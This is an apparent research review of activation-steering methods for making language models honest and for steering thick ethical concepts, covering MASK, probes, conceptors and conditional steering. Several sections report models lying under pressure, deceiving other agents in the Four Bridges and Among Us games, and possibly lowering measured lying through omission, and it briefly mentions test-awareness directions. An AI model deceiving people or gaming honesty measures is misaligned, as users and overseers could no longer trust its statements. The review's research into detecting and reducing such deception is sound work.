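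According to *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, a summary of the MASK results, models lied in 20% to 60% of cases under pressure. Telling them to be honest improved honesty by about 12%, and a form of representation engineering improved it by about 14% in some cases. Later in 2025, *Depth-Wise Activation Steering* spread the steering across many layers, with its strength following a bell curve. This improved MASK scores over both no steering and single-layer steering in six of seven models.

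### Three ways to steer towards honesty

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (April 2026), Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues reported larger gains. They wrote 50 scenarios in which a model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw, and the person affected asks about it. Each scenario has two sets of instructions that differ only at the end, where one tells the model to report truthfully and the other to deflect.

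Llama 3.3 70B answered under both sets of instructions, and the researchers trained a probe to distinguish the two kinds of answer. The probe provides a unit vector $\hat v$, which was close to the difference in means (average cosine 0.94), and a boundary $m$. The position of a hidden state $h$ along this direction is $\rho = h\cdot\hat v$, and the probe classifies tokens with $\rho < m$ as dishonest.

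The simplest of the three methods is ordinary steering, which adds $\alpha\,\Delta\,\hat v$ to every token, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the average honest and dishonest answers along $\hat v$. The other two methods leave a token alone unless $\rho < m$. One moves it to a fixed target, and the other reflects it across the boundary:

$$h' = h + (\mu + \alpha\sigma - \rho)\,\hat v \qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h + 2\alpha(m-\rho)\,\hat v$$

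Here $\mu$ is the average position of the honest answers and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The reflection is exact when $\alpha = 1$, and larger values move the token further.

To see how the methods differ, suppose the boundary is at 0, honest answers average 1, dishonest answers average −1, and $\sigma$ is 0.1. The table uses steering strengths of 4, 36 and 4, which Herbster and colleagues chose for Llama.

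| Position before steering | Fixed vector | Target | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (clearly dishonest) | 7 | 4.6 | 7 |
| −0.1 (slightly dishonest) | 7.9 | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| 1 (honest) | 9 | 1 | 1 |

All three methods push the clearly dishonest token far beyond the honest average. Although the numbers are invented, the overshoot is real, since a target 36 standard deviations past the average honest answer is well outside the range of the training examples. This kind of steering does more than restore the state the model is in when it answers honestly on its own.

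These are the main results for Llama. The first two rows are honesty scores from 0 to 100 on 112 new scenarios in which the model was told to deflect. When told to be honest, it scored 93.

| Measure | No steering | Fixed vector | Target | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, steering prompt and answer | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| Honesty, steering the answer only | 24 | 38 | 42 | 42 |
| MASK | 53.6% | 77.1% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
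| MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 82.2% | about 69% | 65.8% | 78.9% |

The MASK gains are large, and all three methods also raised the score of a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%. The gains were largest when the model had to report well-known facts or facts given in its instructions, which is similar to the training scenarios. They were smaller on less familiar tasks, such as those involving invented statistics.

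### Other explanations for the gains

The second row of the table suggests that much of the effect isn't specific to honesty. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the answer and not the prompt, most of the improvement disappeared. They propose that steering the prompt weakens the instruction to deceive before the model starts writing. A model less influenced by an instruction to lie will lie less, but it may be no more inclined to be honest than before. MASK also uses the prompt to pressure the model to lie, so steering could raise its scores for the same reason.

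Steering towards honesty also made Llama less accurate on exams. Ordinary exam questions often fall on the dishonest side of the boundary, so the target method steers them too, and Llama's exam score fell by 16 points. Exam questions aren't dishonest, so the direction must partly represent something else, perhaps the tone of a frank confession. This problem may be specific to Llama, since Qwen's score fell by less than a point under the same method.

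Herbster and colleagues also didn't test random vectors, and this control is especially important for honesty. When Yuan and colleagues added a little random noise to models' hidden states, deceptive answers were much more likely to become honest than honest answers were to become deceptive. They think deceptive answers occupy smaller, less stable regions of hidden-state space. If so, almost any disturbance could make a deceptive model somewhat more honest, and part of the improvement on MASK might not depend on the steering direction.

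MASK is also limited because it classifies lies of omission as evasion rather than lying, as its creators explain in a forum post also titled *The MASK Benchmark*. A model could therefore lower its measured rate of lying by withholding information. The scenarios written by Herbster and colleagues cover this gap because a model has to disclose its mistake to count as honest.

### Deception without an instruction to deceive

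If steering only weakened instructions to lie, it should do little when there are none. Casey and colleagues tested this by using the target method in the *Four Bridges* game, with the vector that Herbster and colleagues had made for Qwen3.6-27B. Without steering, Qwen deceived the other agents in 86% of games. At steering strengths of 0, 12, 24 and 36, the rate was 67%, 35%, 4% and 0%. (A strength of 0 still moves dishonest-looking tokens to the honest average.)

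The test used only 49 games at each strength and no random vectors for comparison, but noise probably doesn't explain the whole effect. At the highest strength, the model behaved honestly in 92% of games, usually by warning the others about the right room, which a merely confused model would be unlikely to do. It also lost an advantage by being honest, having a food room to itself in only 27% of games with the strongest steering, compared with 80% without steering. However, the informed agent is told that its knowledge is secret and that it should maximise its score, so the vector may have worked partly by making the model less likely to follow instructions.

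Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared spontaneous and instructed deception in Llama 3.1 70B. He told the model to make something up or leave something out in one set of prompts, and gave it only an incentive to do so in the other. He then built difference-in-means vectors from each set and used them to steer the model on both.

The vectors also worked when the model had made something up without being instructed to. Luikham subtracted a fabrication vector in 29 such cases. The vector from instructed deception made 28 of the answers honest (96.55%), and the one from spontaneous deception made 25 honest (86.2%). Random vectors did so in 35% of cases. This control makes the study especially valuable, although the sample is small. The 35% also supports the worry about random disturbances, though some of those answers might have been scored differently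 a second time.

Both vectors also reduced the average omission score, from 49.7 out of 100 to 17.4 and 14.0. Adding them instead made the model more deceptive.

Luikham's probes detected deception well on the tokens of the answer, but the best steering vectors came from the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins. There, a probe for spontaneous deception was right only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The vectors from the two kinds of deception were nearly at right angles at that token, with cosines of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission at the layer where he compared them. If that holds at the layers he steered, two almost unrelated directions can both make the same model more honest.

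### Directions that detect lies but don't steer

Conversely, a direction can detect lies well but be useless for steering. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) found such a direction in the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 by subtracting its hidden states on honest answers from those on lies. Probes trained on lies about geography could perfectly identify lies about science and history.

Nyoma then tried the direction as a steering vector on eight facts that the model knew. Adding it removed the correct word from all eight answers, which first looked like lying, but none passed a stricter test that required a believable false answer. In one, "Everest" became "Snowfall". Subtracting the vector from the hidden states of a lying model never restored the truth.

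This is weak evidence against steering honesty in general. The study used only eight facts and a tiny model, which may have trouble lying convincingly at all. Most of the lies came from a role-playing game, so the direction may have represented fiction, which would explain "Snowfall". However, a vector from a bluffing game did no better. Luikham's results deserve more weight because they come from a model almost fifty times as large and include a random control.

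The failure illustrates a problem that is not specific to honesty. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. From the fifth layer onwards, a probe could perfectly distinguish these from questions about real things. Yet steering with the difference in means made the model invent more answers. Another direction made the model decline to answer, but that direction was nearly perpendicular (about 83°) to one that detected the invented names.

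Researchers have found similar gaps for other concepts that aren't thick:

- *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied conflicting instructions, such as a request for bullet points and another for a numbered list. The direction that best separated the cases scored 0.156 as a means of control, while a different direction scored 0.530.
- In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a direction for whether a gambling outcome was final or only on paper had little influence on how much a model bet.
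- *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for a direction representing whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In a 32-billion-parameter model, steering with it had much the same effect as steering at random, so the problem isn't confined to small models.

Suppose, for example, that lying changes two entries of the hidden state from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. Later layers use the first entry to choose an answer and ignore the second, which is a by-product. A probe with weights $(0, 1)$ detects every lie, but adding $(0, 1)$ to the hidden state does not affect the answer. Adding the difference in means, $(1, 1)$, would work here because it includes the first entry. In a real model, though, the by-products in a difference in means may push the output in unwanted directions.

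### Knowledge and persona

Lying about what one knows involves both having the knowledge and pretending not to have it. In *The Geometry of Lies* (November 2026), Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues looked for a separate direction for each. To get a persona direction, they had Llama 3.3 70B play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. They took the difference in means between the two groups, as with the persona vectors in the previous section.

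The knowledge direction was computed from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The same scripted denial of knowledge followed every question, so it was false after the answerable questions and true after the unanswerable ones. Because the wording is identical, the subtraction can't pick up how the denial is phrased.

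The comparison used 190 replies that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies, because the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer. The main persona direction ranked a lie above an honest denial 72% of the time, but random directions reached as much as 73% on the same replies. The lies and honest denials followed different questions, so even a random direction could pick up some difference between them. The knowledge direction scored 79%.

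Al Zami and colleagues conclude that persona directions mostly track how a reply is worded. The knowledge direction beat random directions on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen. It failed on Gemma, but that test included only 34 lies. Even where it succeeded, it may have detected differences between the questions rather than whether the model knew the answers.

The steering experiments were smaller, with 27 role-played scenarios in which the model had an awkward fact to hide and a reason to hide it. On a scale where 1 means full disclosure, the model averaged 0.48 without steering. Steering it towards the deceptive personas lowered the score to 0.20, while two random vectors barely changed it. Steering the other way raised the score to 0.61, but with so few scenarios the true effect could be zero. The deceptive vector also made the model sound like the characters it came from, so it may have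 worked mainly by changing the model's manner, which in turn led it to conceal more.

When the researchers subtracted the knowledge direction, the model denied knowing the answers to 70% of a set of questions, up from 5%, although it still answered them correctly when asked separately. Random vectors raised the rate by at most ten percentage points. The steered model made false statements about its own knowledge, but nothing had pushed it towards a deceptive character. It is hard to say whether it was lying or giving a faulty report. Al Zami and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive because the experiment was small.

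### Is thickness the problem?

None of the failures has to be explained by honesty being a thick concept. "Invented country" is a purely descriptive concept, yet a direction can detect invented countries without stopping a model from describing them. The failure in Nyoma's experiment could come from the same gap between detecting a concept and controlling what the model writes.

Some of the uneven results probably arise because one label covers several behaviours. Luikham trained a classifier on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. On spontaneous deception, it identified only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions. Making something up, leaving something out, playing a deceptive character and denying what one knows are all dishonest, but they needn't share a direction. This variety alone doesn't make honesty a thick concept, since "vehicle" also covers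 different things.

The successes don't show that steering can handle a thick concept either. Herbster and colleagues built their vector from scenarios in which the model had made a mistake that affected the person asking, so disclosure was always right. In *Four Bridges*, honesty could keep the other agents out of the death room. A vector that simply made the model reveal whatever it knew would do well in both.

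One experiment does include a case where candour is out of place. Herbster and colleagues steered a model playing Among Us, a game in which two impostors try to win by lying to the other players. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with reflection. The 80% figure is more reliable, because the target method also damaged the model's general abilities. The steering suppressed deception very well, but an honest person can bluff in a game whose rules everyone has accepted, so a vector for the virtue of honesty should have left the impostors able to bluff.

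The security flaw would make a better test, with matched cases like those proposed earlier for cruelty and courage. A researcher could steer a model towards honesty when the customer asks about the flaw, and again when a stranger asks before anyone has fixed it. A vector for disclosure would make the model tell both, whereas a model with the virtue of honesty would tell the customer but decline to answer the stranger, without claiming that the code was safe.

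## Do interventions richer than a single direction do better?

Interventions that do more than add one fixed vector often steer better than a difference in means, but the gains vary widely by task. They are worth trying on thick concepts because adding a fixed vector shifts every hidden state the same way, while a frugal monk and a frugal host may require different shifts. None of the main studies tests a case like that, so any conclusion about thick concepts has to be inferred from their results.

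### Steering effects that reverse

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured steering's effect on each question as well as on average. They built difference-in-means vectors from 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality, then steered two models at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they fitted a line to the gap between the model's scores for the two answers, plotted against steering strength. For several behaviours, almost half of the questions had downward slopes, which means that the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour on those questions.

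For some behaviours, the answer format explained part of this. A vector might work better when the desired answer was "Yes" or was labelled B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the formats when building the vectors. For other behaviours, the format explained little.

Braun studied 36 of these behaviours on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and found that steering moved about a third of the answers the wrong way, with a range of 3% to 50% between behaviours. Two properties of the training examples predicted how well a vector would work. The first is how closely the examples agree. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the two hidden states in pair $i$, so that the steering vector $v$ is the average of these differences. If they point in different directions, they partly cancel, and $v$ is short compared with a typical $\Delta_i$:

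$$\frac{\text{average of } \lVert\Delta_i\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert} \ge 1$$

The ratio is 1 only if all the differences point the same way. It was about 2 for the behaviours that steered best and above 4 for those that steered worst. The second predictor is how far apart the two groups lie along $v$, compared with their spread:

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}}$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's positions.

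A thick concept whose valence changes would produce exactly this kind of disagreement. Writing trait first and evaluation second, suppose that becoming frugal moves a monk by $(1, 1)$ and a host by $(1, -1)$. If 80% of the training texts are about monks, the steering vector is

$$0.8\,(1, 1) + 0.2\,(1, -1) = (1,\ 0.6)$$

which adds praise to the hosts as well. With equal numbers of monks and hosts, the vector would be $(1, 0)$, and later layers could work out the valence. Balancing the contexts might therefore help as much as a new steering method.

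Even a better vector may not remove all the unpredictability. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, start from the fact that a space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles, so if a model has more than $d$ concepts, some must overlap. They treat the ideal change to a hidden state as a sum of contributions from many concepts, whose sideways parts, those at right angles to the ideal change, cancel out. An estimated steering vector always misses the ideal direction slightly, and its sideways part may help or hinder the target concept. Different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same ideal change, so a researcher who knows only that change can't tell which sideways pushes will hinder the target. Their experiments on 100 concepts fit this account. Cruelty seems especially prone to this problem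 because it overlaps with violence, suffering and wrongdoing.

### Conceptors

A conceptor is a matrix that acts on many directions at once. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues computed conceptors from hidden states on 100 pairs of sentences, pooling both poles of a concept, such as positive and negative sentiment. If $R$ is the correlation matrix of those hidden states, the conceptor is

$$C = R\,(R + a^{-2}I)^{-1}, \qquad \gamma_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_j + a^{-2}}$$

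Here $\sigma_j$ measures how strongly the $j$-th main direction is present in the hidden states, $\gamma_j$ is the fraction of that direction that the conceptor keeps, and $a$ controls how selective the conceptor is. With $a = 1$, the conceptor keeps 90% of a direction with $\sigma_j = 9$ but only 9% of one with $\sigma_j = 0.1$. To steer, the researcher replaces the hidden state $h$ with $\beta Ch$, or with the milder mixture $(1-\beta)h + \beta Ch$. Both versions scale down the directions that the concept doesn't use, instead of adding a new vector.

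On 500 new prompts, steering a small Gemma model with a sentiment conceptor made its answer score higher on the target than its unsteered answer 68% of the time, compared with 56% for two kinds of added vector. The gains were much smaller for political leaning (53% against 50%) and depression (54% against 50%). The milder mixture produced rambling output in 13% of settings, compared with 30% for a difference vector. But that difference vector was made in an unusual way, by subtracting random sentences from the average of both poles, so the comparison is weak evidence about the standard method.

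Because a conceptor is built from both poles pooled together, it also doesn't determine the valence of the output. On political questions, it raised the probability of left-leaning answers from 64% to 80% in a model that already leaned left. A conceptor built from kind and cruel passages might similarly strengthen whichever tendency the model already had. Since each $\gamma_j$ lies between 0 and 1, the conceptor can shrink the evaluation in a hidden state but not reverse it.

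The more interesting possibility for thick concepts is that conceptors allow logical operations:

$$\text{NOT } C = I - C, \qquad C_A \text{ AND } C_B = (C_A^{-1} + C_B^{-1} - I)^{-1}$$

In one test, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used "abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights" on questions with four possible answers. The probability of the answer about abortion alone rose from 0.20 to 0.27, and the probability of the answer about LGBTQ rights alone fell from 0.31 to 0.22. "Cruelty AND NOT badness" might likewise steer toward cruelty with less general badness mixed in. But if badness is part of cruelty, as separabilists think, this would also remove part of the concept of cruelty.

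"Badness AND suffering" keeps the directions that both conceptors use. This is different from the crude analysis of cruelty, which picks out acts that are bad and also inflict suffering. In the toy model of cruelty, badness and suffering are at right angles, so AND would leave almost nothing. In the experiments, political leaning and sentiment also overlapped little, and combining them with AND made the model no more likely to choose the answer that matched both.

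### Steering that depends on the input

Conditional steering adds a vector only when the input passes a test. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced it because a vector for refusal makes a model refuse everything, including harmless requests. The method has a behaviour vector $v$ and a condition vector $c$, which represents the kind of input that should trigger the behaviour. In the summary given by *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), the rule is roughly

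$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } \cos(h, c) > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) gives a more general reason to adapt to the input: adding the same vector everywhere assumes that every input starts out without the desired property.

Steering with a condition can add praise for a frugal monk and criticism for a frugal host, which no weighted sum of trait and role can do. For courage, the behaviour vector could represent accepting danger, and the condition could be that the goal is worth the danger. This would closely follow Elstein and Hurka's analysis, with the embedded evaluation in the condition. But $c$ would then contain the hard part of the concept, and the method would work only if the model had a direction for worthwhile goals that covered both saving children from burning houses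 and saving Greek civilisation. The nearest existing test on a possibly thick concept is the work on honesty that does not steer tokens that already look honest, but disclosure is the favoured response in most of its scenarios.

Another approach chooses among several directions. In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted each attention head's outputs on texts with a concept into two to six clusters, and did the same for texts without it. They then paired each "without" cluster with a "with" cluster so that the resulting directions were as similar as possible. While the model runs, the method uses the direction that best matches the current input.

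They tested this mainly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Averaged over six models, the better of their two variants improved the score for answers that were both true and informative by 34.2%, compared with 16.2% for the older method, which pushes each head in one fixed direction. In Llama 2, however, the share of true answers barely changed (93.7% before, 92.9% after). The share of informative answers rose from 63.0% to 84.8%, largely because the model declined fewer questions. On prompts designed to provoke toxic replies, adding a single sparse autoencoder feature worked better than the richer method, making 91.7% of replies safe, against 84.7% for the better variant.

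The pairing step could go wrong for a concept whose valence changes. Suppose the clusters are lavish monks, lavish hosts, frugal monks and frugal hosts. The right pairing turns lavish monks into frugal monks and lavish hosts into frugal hosts, which gives two directions that point opposite ways on evaluation. The wrong pairing turns lavish monks into frugal hosts and lavish hosts into frugal monks, which gives two directions that point opposite ways on role. If the model separates good from bad more sharply than monks from hosts, the method will choose the wrong pairing, because that pairing's directions are more alike.

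### Directions for combined targets

If cruelty is more than badness plus suffering, a researcher could extract a direction for the combination itself instead of adding the directions for its parts. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, did this for pairs of personality traits from Carl Jung's theory of types, such as logical analysis and openness to possibilities. They had models play more than 2,100 fictional characters and scored each character on each trait. For a pair of traits, they added the two scores, took the ten highest and ten lowest characters, and computed the difference in means. They then asked how much of this joint direction $u_{12}$ the single-trait directions could explain:

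$$r = \min_{w_1, w_2} \lVert u_{12} - w_1u_1 - w_2u_2 \rVert$$

Since $u_{12}$ has length 1, a perfect fit leaves a residual of 0 and a useless one leaves 1. The average was 0.38 for Llama, 0.35 for Qwen and 0.19 for Gemma, about half of what unrelated traits gave. A residual of 0.38 is only about 14% of the direction's squared length, though Zai and colleagues call the remainder substantial. In contrast, Reblitz-Richardson's directions for moral dilemmas had about 88% left unexplained. The difference may come partly from how the researchers chose their examples, because selecting characters by the sum of two scores favours a direction that is also a sum.

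A test on cruelty should therefore select passages by whether readers call the act cruel, not by adding ratings for badness and suffering. The researcher could then compare steering with the direct vector to steering with the best-fitting sum. If the sum worked as well in unfamiliar cases, the model's concept would look separable, even if the residual were large. Zai and colleagues did not make this comparison for the traits they studied. They also measured steering by the model's answers to a questionnaire, so their results concern wording more than conduct. A joint direction is also still one fixed vector, so it does not solve the problem of changes in valence.

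Non-linear methods for finding directions have the same limit. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, trained non-linear predictors to detect a concept, found the directions that most affected the predictions, and added those to the hidden states. By adding two concepts together, they steered a model towards dishonest answers in Shakespearean English. To find a direction, they averaged over the training examples:

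$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}$$

where $f$ is the predictor, and took the direction along which $M$ is largest. Suppose $f$ has learned the valence of frugality perfectly, as the product of trait $t$ and role $r$. Its gradient is $(r, t)$, and averaging over the four cases makes $M$ the identity matrix, so no direction in the plane of trait and role stands out. A predictor can thus classify every monk and host correctly without yielding a vector that steers them all correctly.

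### Filtering a direction with a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders can remove some of the unwanted content from a difference-in-means vector. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept the features whose average activation differed most between texts with a concept and texts without it, and set the others to zero. They then rebuilt the hidden states and computed the steering vector from them. The rebuilt states included the part of each original state that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that part still contributed to the vector.

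The results on Llama 3.1 8B were mixed. For sycophancy, the success rate of the difference in means rose from 16% to between 20% and 26%, depending on the number of features kept. For corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), it went from 14% to between 10% and 18%, and for refusal it fell from 34% to between 26% and 32%. Each rate is based on 50 prompts, so a single prompt changes it by two percentage points.

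Sycophancy is arguably a thick concept, since calling someone sycophantic both describes and criticises them. But a model can score well by agreeing with the user more often, even when the agreement isn't flattery. The filter also wouldn't separate cruelty from general badness, because features for wrongdoing would be among those that differ most between cruel and ordinary passages. To remove those features, the researcher would need comparison passages that were equally bad but not cruel.

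### Prompting

A user can ask for courage by name in a prompt and leave the model to apply the word. The instruction stays in the context, where attention heads can use it differently for each new sentence, so its effect can depend on the case without any clusters or conditions. Prompting easily beat most steering methods in AxBench, but most of the concepts tested there were not about ethics.

In a closer comparison, Wang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B choose between two ways of dividing payoffs with an anonymous partner, and estimated how far its choices followed each of four traits. They compared steering against two prompts, one that only named a type of person and one that also explained how such a person decides. "Fixed" means one direction per attention head, and "input-dependent" means their nearest-cluster variant.

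| Trait | No steering | Fixed | Input-dependent | Prompt: named | Prompt: explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | 0.256 | 0.404 | 0.445 | 0.578 | 0.674 |
| Dislike of inequality | 0.085 | 0.567 | 0.561 | 0.522 | 0.798 |
| Self-interest | 0.557 | 0.613 | 0.657 | 0.547 | 0.680 |
| Concern for total welfare | 0.086 | 0.461 | 0.527 | 0.468 | 0.781 |

Input-dependent steering averaged 0.55, barely above the prompt that only named the trait (0.53) and fixed steering (0.51). The prompt with an explanation averaged 0.73, but it included the rule for choosing. There is no agreed rule for courage or cruelty, so for thick concepts the prompt that only names the trait is the fairer comparison. That prompt may work better for thick concepts than it did in this game, since the model's training data contains far more about courage than about aversion to unequal payoffs.

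Prompting reveals little about how the model represents a concept. An instruction changes hidden states throughout the network, and a good answer doesn't show whether evaluation and description have separate directions, or at which layer they combine.

Turning the prompt into a vector doesn't avoid this problem. Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, some of which told the model to show or avoid a behaviour. The instructions made the vectors very stable: for most behaviours, a vector built from only ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. Yet with every kind of prompt, steering moved between 29% and 43% of answers the wrong way. An instruction is useful because its effect can differ from one case to the next, and averaging may discard that variation.

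Prompts can still help researchers interpret a failed steering experiment. In the burning house example, a researcher could ask the model to write about a courageous person and see whether it treats going back for a child differently from going back for a phone. If the prompted model draws the distinction and the steered one doesn't, the model can use the concept but the vector has failed to capture it. If neither does, the problem may lie in the model, in which case a richer intervention wouldn't help.
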